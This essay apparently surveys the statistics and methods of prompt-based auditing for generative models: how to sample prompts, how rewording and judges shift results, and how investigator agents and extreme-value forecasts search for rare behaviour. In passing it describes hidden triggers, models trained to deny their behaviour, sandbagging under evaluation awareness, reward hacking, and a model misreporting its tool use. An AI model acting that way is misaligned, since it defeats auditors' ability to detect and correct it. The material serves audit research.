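# Why prompt-based elicitation is fragile for auditing generative models

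## What a prompt-based audit measures

A generative model is a program, trained on large collections of text or images, that produces new text, pictures, sound or code in response to an instruction, called a prompt. Companies, regulators and outside researchers want to know what a model will do before many people use it. They cannot simply work this out by reading the model's weights, the millions or billions of unlabelled numbers that produce its behaviour. *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) describes auditing as a systematic process of gathering evidence about an entity, evaluating it and communicating the result. It distinguishes between audits of the company that builds a model, the model itself, and the products that other firms build on it.

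In a prompt-based audit, the auditor sends prompts to a model and judges the model by its outputs. Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *What Lurks Within?*, call this the dominant strategy for checking what shared image generators can produce, and much safety testing of chatbots works the same way.

### The procedure

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot invents sources. She first has to define the behaviour closely enough that two readers of the same answer would agree on whether it occurred. For example, she must decide whether a real article cited with the wrong year counts. Then she chooses prompts, which she may write herself, take from a published list, generate with another model or draw from real conversations. She runs the model on them, and a judge marks each output as showing the behaviour or not. The judge may be a person, a trained classifier or a second language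 model with written instructions. From the marks she infers something about the model, for instance that it rarely invents sources.

The definition of failure alone can change an audit's result. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) counts failures in three ways: harmful answers only; harmful answers and failures to refuse; and harmful answers, failures to refuse, and gibberish. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS produced gibberish 6.10% of the time and Google's Gemma almost never did, but Gemma had the higher rate of non-refusal, 14.14%. Widening the definition therefore raises the two models' failure rates by different amounts.

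In a large recent example from OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. A grader model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers used the share of replies with each kind to forecast its rate after release, and later checked the forecasts by grading real traffic the same way.

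### What a model does with a prompt

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one, appends it and repeats. The same prompt can therefore lead to different answers, and each prompt has some probability of producing a given behaviour. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) computes bounds on the probability that a given prompt produces a harmful output.

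The auditor samples twice, once among prompts and once among the answers to each. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows how easily the two are confused. Anthropic tested Claude 2, an early chatbot, on 328 prompts with five responses each, and reported that four prompts (1.2%) had at least one response scored as more harmful than a fixed refusal. Users receive individual responses, but Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 were harmful, so an outsider cannot calculate the rate per response.

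A diffusion model is an image generator that turns random noise into a picture over many steps, guided by a text prompt. During training, the developer adds noise to real pictures and the network learns to predict that noise. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step. A text encoder has meanwhile turned the prompt into a list of numbers, p. At each step the network predicts the noise with the prompt, ε(p), and with an empty prompt, ε(∅), and the program combines the two:

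ε = ε(∅) + η (ε(p) − ε(∅)), with η greater than 1.

A larger η makes pictures follow the prompt more closely and vary less. Because the prompt steers the process, the network may be able to draw a particular face that never appears until a prompt steers towards it.

Many image models in circulation are a base model plus an adapter, a small file of weight changes that specialises the base model, for example to one person or style. The common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Much of a model consists of large matrices. For a matrix W with d rows and k columns, LoRA leaves W as it is and trains two thin matrices, B (d rows, r columns) and A (r rows, k columns). Their product has the same shape as W, and the specialised model uses

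W′ = W + ΔW, where ΔW = BA.

With d = k = 1,000 and r = 8, W has a million entries, and B and A together have 16,000. Yuan and colleagues give the size of an adapter for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 as about 25 megabytes when r = 32, compared with around 5 gigabytes for the full model. People can make and share thousands of these adapter files.

People who train an adapter usually tie the new subject to a trigger, which is a word, phrase or condition that must be present before a trained behaviour appears. The trigger may be the subject's name or an unrelated word, and uploaders sometimes disguise it or leave it out of the adapter's description.

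### Two assumptions and three failures

Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability or behaviour that it has. A prompt-based audit assumes that the auditor can find prompts that reveal the behaviour, and that the judge will recognise the behaviour in the output. Yuan and colleagues state these two assumptions for image models and call both fragile.

The judge gets less attention than the prompts and probably deserves more. Image classifiers mostly learn from natural photographs and do worse on synthetic images. For text, the judge is often a language model. *BLOOM-WILT* (2026), which describes an automated audit of this sort, lists the judge's reliability among the limits on its scores. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) cites evidence that a benchmark score can shift when evaluators change the judge but keep the same responses, and that a judge gives higher scores to models whose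 mistakes resemble its own.

Even with a perfect judge, an audit can go wrong through unstable measurement, incomplete search or concealment.

A model's output or score can change when someone rewords or reformats a prompt without changing its meaning. This prompt sensitivity makes measurements unstable. Two auditors can word the same question differently, count the answers correctly and still report different results. Averaging over many wordings reduces the instability.

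Incomplete search means the auditor never tries the prompts on which the model readily shows the behaviour. This can happen even if nobody has hidden the behaviour, because the number of possible prompts is practically limitless.

Concealment means that someone, or the model itself, hides the behaviour from the auditor. A developer can train a model to misbehave only when it sees a trigger, or to deny its behaviour when asked. A model can also sandbag, which means performing below its ability on a test, either by design or as its own strategy. Sandbagging is easier when the model recognises that it is being tested, known as evaluation awareness, because it can then behave well during the test and differently afterwards. Adding more prompts of the same kind does little to reveal concealed behaviour, because the same mechanism hides it from all of them.

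The auditor often cannot tell which kind of failure occurred. If an adapter's description omits its trigger word, the maker may have left it out by mistake or to hide it, and the audit gives the same clean result in both cases.

### What a hit proves, and what a clean result proves

One reproducible output is enough to show that a model can produce it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) explains that a success establishes a lower bound on a model's ability, but a failure sets no upper bound, because a better method might have succeeded. In the paper's example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws in one benchmark. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and a better procedure, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. Auditors can also use training-based elicitation,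 which trains a model further on examples of a task, to reveal ability that prompts did not.

A hit shows that a model has a behaviour only if it is not a false alarm. If an audit procedure raises a false alarm with probability ε, a reproduced hit multiplies the odds that the model has the behaviour by up to 1/ε, which is a factor of 100 for ε = 1%. Even a real hit does not show that the behaviour is common or that an ordinary user will ever encounter it.

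Suppose a behaviour appears on a share p of the prompts an auditor draws from, and she draws n of them independently. Each prompt misses the behaviour with probability 1 − p, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1/10,000 and n = 1,000, this is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%, so about nine in ten such audits would give a clean result for a model that has the behaviour. Kaur calculates that the auditor would need almost 30,000 prompts to push the chance of a miss below 5%.

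The chance of observing a rare behaviour depends on np, the number of conversations sampled multiplied by the probability that the behaviour occurs in each one. Williams and colleagues concede that a simulation of 1 million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million, where np is 0.1. They suggest over-sampling risky conversations and correcting for the skew afterwards.

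The auditor does not know p, but she can calculate the largest p that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Medical researchers call this the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for drug trials in which no patient came to harm. No hits in 1,000 prompts thus gives a 95% upper bound of 3/1,000, which still allows an expected 3,000 occurrences in a million uses. The auditor cannot tell from her clean result whether the true number is close to that or zero.

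Two complications loosen the bound further. Prompts from the same template tend to succeed or fail together, so a thousand of them provide less information than a thousand independent prompts. For groups of 25 prompts with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, a standard correction that Kaur applies divides the sample size by 3.4, leaving the equivalent of roughly 290 independent prompts. Separately, a judge who catches only half the instances doubles the bound to 6/1,000.

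All of this holds only for Q, the distribution from which the auditor drew prompts. Let P be the distribution of users' prompts. If the behaviour occurs only on prompts that are almost absent from Q but very common in P, the audit can miss it even though nearly every user encounters it. In the extreme case, the behaviour requires a secret trigger that no prompt in Q contains. Then p is zero under Q, and the chance of missing the behaviour is (1 − 0)ⁿ = 1, however many prompts the auditor draws.

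Such gaps also occur without a secret trigger. *Propensity Inference* (2026) reports how often models took unsanctioned actions in several test environments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in none of 1,076 samples in one environment and in 1,326 of 2,498 (53%) in another, though some cases may reflect confusion about the task rather than ill intent. By the rule of three, the first result would mean a rate below about 0.3%, so an auditor who tested only that environment would have been badly misled despite having a decent sample size.

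Clean results can be very informative about how often a fairly common behaviour occurs. Kaur compares two hypotheses for a test of 520 prompts: that a model misbehaves on 1% of prompts, and that it does so on 0.5%. A clean run gives 3.8 bits of evidence for the lower rate, where one bit doubles the odds. A run with exactly one failure also favours the lower rate, by 2.8 bits, because a rate of 1% would have produced about five failures. If both rates are a hundred times smaller, a clean run gives only 0.04 bits for the lower rate, and a single failure gives nearly one bit for the higher rate. Negative findings are therefore weakest for rare behaviours, and for any behaviour outside the sampled distribution.

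### Testing the audit itself

To learn how often an audit misses something, researchers need models whose behaviour they already know. A model organism, a term borrowed from biology, is a model trained to have a known hidden behaviour so that others can test audit methods on it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 model organisms, with behaviours such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. In an auditing game, one team prepares models, and another team must work out which ones have a hidden behaviour, and what it is, without being told.

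An audit can find a planted behaviour only if the model has it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them. Each had to show its behaviour on more than half of its trigger prompts and clearly more often than a control model, and only seven passed. If an auditor finds nothing in one of the other six, the audit may not be at fault.

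An audit's false positive rate is the share of harmless models that it wrongly flags. A rate of 1% across 10,000 harmless adapters means 100 false positives. When a detector produces a score rather than a yes-or-no result, researchers often report the AUROC, which is the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

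### The case for prompting

Prompting needs only black-box access, meaning a model's inputs and outputs. White-box access covers its weights, activations (the intermediate values it computes) or gradients (which show how changes to the weights or the input would alter the result). *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) treats the two as ends of a spectrum. Companies resist giving deeper access because they fear exposing trade secrets and private data. An outsider with an ordinary account can start prompting immediately, and a fixed list of prompts costs little more than the use of the model. Searching for new prompts costs more, and for image models it often takes hundreds of rounds per model.

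Prompting also compared well with other auditing methods in at least one direct test. Sheshadri and colleagues had an automated investigator look for behaviours planted in their models. It identified the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 52% to 58% with tools that used a second model to write many varied prompts. None of the tools that examined the model's internals did as well. Most of the gain was on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, so the result may not apply to better-hidden behaviour.

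Prompting directly observes the kind of behaviour that users will see, whereas a reading of a model's internals has to be translated into a prediction about behaviour. With realistic prompts, the results can closely predict behaviour in deployment. Across 60 comparisons, the rates that Williams and colleagues forecast for OpenAI's models correlated at 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, with the rates they later measured. Their least accurate forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned its use of the browser tool as a calculator while falsely presenting this as a web search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2. They attributed most of that error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

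## How rewording a question changes a language model's audit result

Prompt sensitivity is the easiest audit problem to measure, because the auditor only has to reword her questions, run the model again and compare the scores. Most measurements so far come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, so we know more about how rewording affects tests of knowledge and bias than about how it affects behaviour in long, open-ended conversations.

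### FormatSpread

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, studied layout changes that hardly anyone would expect to matter. A benchmark prompt usually consists of labelled fields, such as "Passage:" followed by a text and "Answer:" followed by a gap for the model to fill. The researchers wrote a grammar, a set of rules that generates layouts by varying the capitals in the labels, the punctuation after them, the spacing between fields and the numbering of the options. The labels' wording stays the same, so it is fairly safe to treat the formats as equivalent.

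They wanted to know the performance spread, which is the accuracy of the best format minus the accuracy of the worst. Testing hundreds of formats on a thousand questions each is expensive, so their method, FormatSpread, concentrates on the formats most likely to be the extremes. For each format i it keeps a tally of the questions tried, Nᵢ, and the questions answered correctly, Sᵢ. In each round it draws a plausible accuracy for every format from the distribution

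θᵢ ~ Beta(αᵢ + Sᵢ, βᵢ + Nᵢ − Sᵢ),

where αᵢ and βᵢ encode a prior guess, and it tests the format with the highest draw on another batch of questions. A format with few tests so far has a wide distribution and still gets an occasional turn, while a format with a long, poor record almost never does. Half the budget goes on finding the best format in this way. The other half goes on finding the worst, by taking the lowest draw each time. With 320 formats and 51,200 answers, or 160 per format on average, this technique (Thompson sampling) came within one point of the true spread. Dividing the same budget equally among the formats gave an error of four points.

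Sclar and colleagues tested three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2, two versions of a smaller model named Falcon, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. With only ten prompt formats per task, the median accuracy gap between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points. They highlight a gap of 76 points for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, but the largest in the paper is 87.6 points, on one task for a compressed version of the 70-billion-parameter model. One task, classifying the stereotype in a short passage, is close to what a bias auditor might ask. Removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised the smallest LLaMA-2's accuracy on it from 4.3% to 82.6%.

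Changing the format could also reverse the ranking of two models. When either of the two larger LLaMA-2 models led by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the other led by at least two points in a different format. Both leads were usually statistically significant, so a significance test on one format would not have revealed the reversal. Results from similar formats also didn't help predict the effect of a new one. When Sclar and colleagues changed a format in two small steps, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about a third of cases, the rate expected if the three accuracy scores were in random order.

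### Newer models

Those models are now old. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews later work, including a study in which Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks and found that paraphrasing changed the models' ranking as well as their scores. The reported effects are much smaller for recent commercial models, though the studies are not directly comparable.

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks in four ways. They introduced word-level errors such as typos, padded the prompt with stray characters such as quotation marks, added context such as a persona, and had GPT-4o paraphrase the question. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in points, from the original question to the worst alteration of each kind, averaged over the six benchmarks.

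| Model | Word-level errors | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing, the change auditors worry about most, had little effect on any of these models except GPT-5, which ran at its minimum reasoning setting. Typos made all of them perform worse. Romanou and colleagues note that GPT-4o's paraphrases may make questions easier by tidying the language, which would hide some of the drop in performance that human rewording causes.

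They also separated hard questions from unstable ones. Let Y be 1 when the model answers correctly and 0 when it does not. Then

Var(Y) = V(item) + V(prompt).

V(item) is the variance across questions of qᵢ, the share of variants under which the model answers question i correctly, and V(prompt) is the average of qᵢ(1 − qᵢ). A question adds nothing to V(prompt) if the model always gets it right or always gets it wrong, and adds the most if the model gets it right under half of the variants. V(prompt) made up more than a quarter of the total for the two commercial models and about half for most of the open ones. Since each variant ran only once, that fraction may include some randomness between runs, and Romanou and colleagues treat it as an upper bound.

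A single kind of alteration changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. This sounds worse than it is, because six models form 15 pairs and one swap between two close neighbours counts as a changed ranking.

### AUGMENT and realistic paraphrases

Rewordings matter more to an auditor when they resemble the way people write. A model that does worse on questions in a particular dialect disadvantages the people who write in it, whereas very few people will ever end a question with a row of quotation marks. *Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces AUGMENT, a framework for generating realistic paraphrases of five types: changing prepositions, replacing words with synonyms, switching between active and passive voice, making the style formal, and rewriting in African American English.

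For each type of rewording, a language model receives explicit rules, examples, and constraints such as leaving all other words unchanged. It writes up to five candidates for each sentence, and every candidate must pass three checks.

- Instruction adherence: the sentence changed in the intended way and in no other. The software compares the edits, tags parts of speech, or applies a classifier for formality or dialect.
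- Semantic similarity: the meaning survived. The software compares numerical representations of the two sentences.
- Realism: a person might plausibly have written the sentence. The software compares how predictable a language model finds the paraphrase and the original.

AUGMENT keeps the first candidate that passes all three checks, or the original sentence if none passes. This fallback probably makes models look more consistent than they are, because some of the questions counted as paraphrases are unchanged.

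Chataigner and colleagues then audited nine open models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, on a benchmark of social bias (BBQ) and one of general knowledge (MMLU). Averaged over all five types of rewording, no model's accuracy on the bias benchmark changed by more than 1.2% of its original value. Individual types had larger effects. Llama-3-8B's accuracy changed by only −0.12% on average, but it rose by 1.92% under formal style and fell by 1.6% under synonyms. For Gemma3-12B, the strongest model, changes of voice lowered accuracy by 7.34% on questions about disability and raised it by 3.1% on questions about sexual orientation. An auditor could therefore have ignored wording when reporting one overall bias score for that model, but not when reporting on its treatment of disabled people.

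I would not lean heavily on the 7.34%, however.

Human annotators checked a sample of the paraphrases. Of the voice changes that passed the automatic checks, they accepted only 43%, so some of the fall may come from garbled sentences. The formal-style results are easier to trust because the annotators accepted 93% of those paraphrases.

### Prompt multiplicity

If a model answers 35 of 100 questions correctly under each of two prompts, it scores 35% both times, even if the two sets of 35 have no question in common. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) uses the term prompt multiplicity for cases where equivalent prompts give different answers to individual questions, and focuses mainly on cases where overall accuracy hardly changes.

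Ganesh and colleagues measure how much answers vary between prompts in two ways. Ambiguity is the share of questions in a benchmark for which at least two of the prompts produce different answers. Self-consistency is calculated for each question, and is the probability that two randomly chosen prompts produce the same answer. If nine prompts out of ten lead to one answer and the tenth to another, self-consistency is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. With a split of eight to two, it is 0.68. They classify anything below 0.8 as randomness, even when the benchmark's usual prompt produces the right answer.

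On Med-HALT, a test of medical knowledge, Llama2-13B-Chat and Llama3-8B-Instruct both scored about 35%, and the standard deviation of each score across prompts was under half a percentage point. Ambiguity was 61% for Llama2-13B-Chat and 31% for Llama3-8B-Instruct. These percentages may not apply to rewording, since the prompts differed only in the order of the answer options, and they may not apply to current models, since both models are old. Ambiguity also depends on the number of prompts tested, because adding a prompt can raise it but never lower it.

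One Med-HALT question concerns a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease. Llama3-8B chose different drugs when the order of the options changed, while Llama3-8B-Instruct chose tetracycline every time, which is wrong and carries known risks in pregnancy. Benchmarks score these errors alike, but a user who asks twice may notice the first model's inconsistency, whereas the second model will repeat the same bad advice. Overall accuracy doesn't help a patient who receives a single answer, yet *From Model Multiplicity to Prompt Multiplicity* (Ganesh, 2025) argues that work on prompt sensitivity has mostly focused on it and neglected the stability of individual decisions.

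### Is the sensitivity an artefact?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the measured sensitivity to rewording comes from the scoring. Many benchmarks score answers by a rigid rule, such as looking for exact wording, or ignoring what the model writes and checking which option it rates as most probable. If a new template leads the model to write "Fifty years" where the answer key has "50 years", a word-matching rule gives the correct answer only half marks.

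One study ran seven models on six benchmarks with twelve templates each, and compared rigid scoring with a language model that judged whether each answer meant the same as the key. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% under rigid scoring, and the standard deviation was 28 points, compared with half a point under the judge. The average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 with the judge. Variation also fell from 14 points to 2 for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which is from the generation that Sclar and colleagues tested. Sclar and colleagues scored answers by probability ranking and prefix matching, so the objection that rigid scoring inflates variation applies directly to their largest gaps.

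Individual answers are less stable than average scores when a question is reworded. Hua and colleagues had three students mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates. For 73% of the questions, the answer was correct under every template or under none. They present this as evidence of stability, which it is for an average score, but correctness changed with the template on the other 27%. A rigid scoring rule can't explain those changes, because people marked the answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, correctness changed on 48% of the questions. The ranking of the four open models on GPQA still varied between templates when a model judged the answers, with an average correlation of 0.50.

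A second difficulty is that many audits have no answer key. Hua and colleagues' judge only had to decide whether two answers matched, whereas a safety auditor's judge must decide whether a reply is harmful, and that verdict depends on how the judge's instructions are worded. For *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected six models' replies to 400 harmful requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge them under twelve sets of instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's replies judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Most of the variation came from requests for copyrighted text, where the judge's verdicts differed by up to 39.6 points, compared with at most 5.4 in any other category. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment does not show which instructions were best.

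Audit results also depend on which model judges the responses. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), two judge models' estimates of how often chatbots refused harmless requests had a correlation of 0.99, but their estimates of how often chatbots complied with harmful ones had a correlation of only 0.36. Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful compliance was 0.11% with one judge and 1.12% with the other. Hua and colleagues' solution to exaggerated sensitivity works well on benchmarks with clear answers. For harmfulness, replacing a matching rule with a model judge removes one source of error but introduces another.

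### Reporting a distribution

Auditors usually address this by sampling many wordings and reporting the distribution of scores. The auditor first decides whose wordings the sample should represent, then collects or generates them and checks that each keeps the original question's meaning. She runs every model on the same wordings, with the same judge. Zhang suggests also varying the judge's instructions and reporting the range of scores across several versions.

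In a hypothetical example, an auditor asks two chatbots for studies that support each of 1,000 claims and counts the answers that contain an invented source. She repeats the test with five wordings of the request.

| Wording (invented data) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Which studies support this claim? | 4% | 7% |
| Name the studies that support this claim. | 5% | 8% |
| What research backs up this claim? | 6% | 8% |
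| Please list studies supporting this claim. | 5% | 7% |
| wich studys suport this claim | 25% | 10% |
| **Mean** | **9%** | **8%** |
| **Range** | **4–25%** | **7–10%** |
| **Worst case** | **25%** | **10%** |

With any one of the first four wordings, the auditor would have reported that Model A invents fewer sources than Model B, but with the fifth she would have reported the opposite. Sampling error on each rate is about one point, which is too small to explain the fifth result. In a full report, she would say that Model A does better than Model B on carefully typed questions and much worse on misspelt ones, and that Model B is more predictable.

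The means favour Model B slightly, but only because each wording counts equally. Suppose a share w of real users type like the fifth wording and the rest are spread evenly over the other four. Model A's expected rate is then (5 + 20w)% and Model B's is (7.5 + 2.5w)%. These are equal when w = 1/7, so Model A is the better choice if fewer than about 14% of users misspell their questions in this way. Auditors who report a mean over wordings should therefore say whose wordings they used, which is the practical reason for AUGMENT's attempt to imitate real users.

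The worst case does not depend on those weights, which makes it useful where a single failure would be serious, but it does depend on how many wordings the auditor tried and how they were chosen. Sclar and colleagues estimated that testing 20 formats instead of 10 would widen the spread by at least five points on about 17% of tasks. Auditors can compare ranges or worst cases from two audits only if both used similar numbers of wordings, sampled in similar ways.

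She should also report how many individual claims changed outcome between wordings. Model A's rates differ by 21 points between the first and last wordings, so at least 21% of the claims must have changed. For Model B, the minimum is only 3%, but the true figure could be as high as 40% if the model fails on a different set of claims under each wording. The table's summary rows don't show the true figure, but the auditor already has the data to calculate it.

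Testing many versions of a prompt multiplies the number of runs, and not every audit needs it. Sclar and colleagues accept that testing a single format is reasonable for someone building a system that will always use that format. It is also reasonable for someone auditing a product that inserts each request into one fixed template, provided that users cannot type freely into it.

### Behaviour that no paraphrase reaches

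A faithful paraphrase keeps the original question's meaning, so if the question lacks a model's trigger, the paraphrase will normally lack it too. The mean, range and worst case across the paraphrases could then all be zero, the best possible audit result, even though the trigger was never tested.

A model that answers consistently when questions are reworded can still behave badly, as the tetracycline case shows. Inconsistent answers don't prove that a model is hiding something, because benign models also respond differently when someone changes the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. To find behaviour that depends on something absent from her questions, an auditor has to change what she asks, which requires searching for unusual prompts.

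## Searching for prompts that expose rare behaviour

An auditor can write unusual prompts by hand, but she will think of only a small fraction of the possible ones. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained a second language model, the investigator, to take a behaviour as input and write prompts that bring it out in a target model. The target was usually Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. Many earlier methods ran a new search for every behaviour. An investigator does most of the compute-heavy searching during training, and can then propose prompts for a new behaviour with no more compute than it needs to write any other text.

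### Training an investigator

In string elicitation, the simpler version of the task, the target must produce an exact piece of text, y. Given a prompt x, the target produces y with probability pₘ(y | x), and the investigator looks for an x that makes this probability high. On its own, that goal is too easy. Anyone can get "over the lazy dog" out of a model by asking it to repeat "over the lazy dog", and an auditor learns nothing from this about when the model would produce the phrase unasked. Li and colleagues therefore maximise

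E[log pₘ(y | x)] + β₁H(p_θ) − β₂H(p_θ, pₘ),

where p_θ is the investigator's distribution over prompts. The entropy H(p_θ) is high when the investigator writes many different prompts. The cross-entropy H(p_θ, pₘ) is high when the prompts are improbable as text, like the gibberish that some earlier optimisers produced. The weights β₁ and β₂ set how much variety and fluency count.

In the first stage of training, supervised fine-tuning, the researchers gave the target model prompts from an existing dataset, recorded its replies, and trained the investigator on the same pairs in reverse, so that it learned to guess the prompt from the reply. They used a million pairs for ordinary web text. After this stage, the investigator writes prompts on the right subject, but those prompts often fail to produce the exact reply.

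They then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs in which one is better. The investigator writes several prompts for the same string, the software checks which prompt in each pair makes the string more probable, and training makes the investigator more likely to write prompts like the ones that did better. This raised the success rate but reduced the variety of prompts. In some runs, the investigator learned to do little except ask for repetition.

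To recover variety, Li and colleagues ran DPO several more times, each time starting from the fine-tuned investigator but with a new reward:

r(x, y) = log pₘ(y | x) − λ log p_prev(x | y).

Here p_prev is the average of the investigators from earlier rounds. A prompt that those investigators would probably have written now receives a lower reward, which pushes the new investigator towards a different approach. The procedure is a form of Frank–Wolfe optimisation. In one experiment, the investigators first used repetition, then prompts that opened with a table of facts, and then passages that the target string naturally continued. On 4,096 test strings, the pooled investigators had an entropy of 1.43, compared with 0.40 after a single round of DPO, and their best prompt for each string was also slightly better.

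Auditors rarely care about an exact string. Rubric elicitation instead defines the behaviour with a written description, such as "the response supports the claim that red capes anger bulls", and uses a verifier model to estimate the probability that a response fits it. Li and colleagues use one model to write a response that would satisfy the description and another to write a prompt that should produce that response. When they generated prompts directly from descriptions, DPO did no better than fine-tuning alone.

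### What the success rates mean

For hallucinations, the researchers took 3,600 false answers from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, and asked the investigator to make the target support each one. For odd behaviour, they extracted 3,804 descriptions from a psychiatric manual, such as one of a speaker who has intrusive thoughts and tries to suppress them through repetitive actions. The table shows the share of behaviours that the investigator elicited at least once in 25 tries.

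| Training | False claims | Odd behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 81.7% | 75.5% |
| One round of DPO | 83.7% | 80.6% |
| All rounds pooled | 85.2% | 80.7% |

Fine-tuning accounts for most of the success, and the later stages added about four or five points. Variety also helped, as the share of false claims elicited rose to 93% when Li and colleagues gave each of three rounds its own 25 tries.

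These figures measure how often a search finds a prompt that works, not how often Llama-3.1 8B hallucinates. If every prompt had the same chance q of working, a q of about 7% would be enough for an 85% success rate over 25 tries, since 1 − (1 − q)²⁵ = 0.85. With 75 tries, the same q would succeed on 99.7% of the claims. The actual figure was 93%, which suggests that some false claims are much harder to elicit than others, and averaging over all 3,600 claims hides this variation.

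Some of the hits are also debatable. To make the target support the claim that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires, the investigator wrote a first-person account of being bitten. The target replied in the same style, describing an enzyme in the vampire's saliva that alters DNA. A human reader might well call this fiction rather than a false belief. Li and colleagues also report some reward hacking, in which the investigator satisfied the judge without producing the intended behaviour. In these two experiments, the verifier that guided training was the same model as the target. An auditor would have to read the hits before reporting them.

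An investigator trained against one model may also do badly against another. When Li and colleagues tested this with harmful requests, prompts found using Llama-3.1 8B succeeded on 98% of the requests with a larger Llama model, but on 26% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Forecasting from the highest-risk prompts

A search may find a prompt so contrived that no user would ever send it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) instead uses a random sample of prompts to estimate how bad the worst prompt would be in a much larger set.

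They rely on the elicitation probability of a prompt, p, which is the chance that one sampled answer shows the behaviour. A single answer only gives a yes or no. Many answers to the same prompt may reveal that it works once in 500 attempts, and an auditor can use such small probabilities even if her original audit was clean. Jones and colleagues convert each one into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which spreads out the small values. They then turn to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For a large family of distributions, the share of prompts scoring above ψ, written S(ψ), follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale once ψ is high enough:

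log S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a negative.

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the sample. To forecast the highest score among n prompts, they set S = 1/n, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, and convert back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)). The straight line is an assumption, because extreme value theory also allows two other shapes for the tail. They justify their choice partly by analogy with regularities researchers have found in model training.

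Suppose an auditor measures 1,000 prompts, and the ten highest elicitation probabilities lie exactly on such a line, from 0.1% for the tenth-highest to 1% for the highest. If she had drawn only one answer from each of those ten prompts, she would have had about a 3% chance of seeing the behaviour. The top 1% of prompts start at p = 10⁻³ and the top 0.1% at p = 10⁻², so making the group ten times smaller multiplies the exponent by 2/3. The line (here a ≈ −5.7 and b ≈ −15.6) extends this pattern to smaller groups.

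| Number of prompts | Exponent of p | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (measured) | −2 | 1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.33 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −0.89 | 13% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | −0.59 | 26% |

To measure a probability of 0.1% by sampling, an auditor needs thousands of answers to the same prompt. Jones and colleagues suggest giving up early on prompts that are unlikely to reach the top ten. In most of their own experiments, they computed the probability of one particular answer instead of sampling. This takes a single pass through the model but misses every other way of saying the same thing.

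They tested the forecasts on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological subjects, with 100,000 prompts for each. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and the base models behind them. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4, a factor of about 250. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for their straight-line fit.

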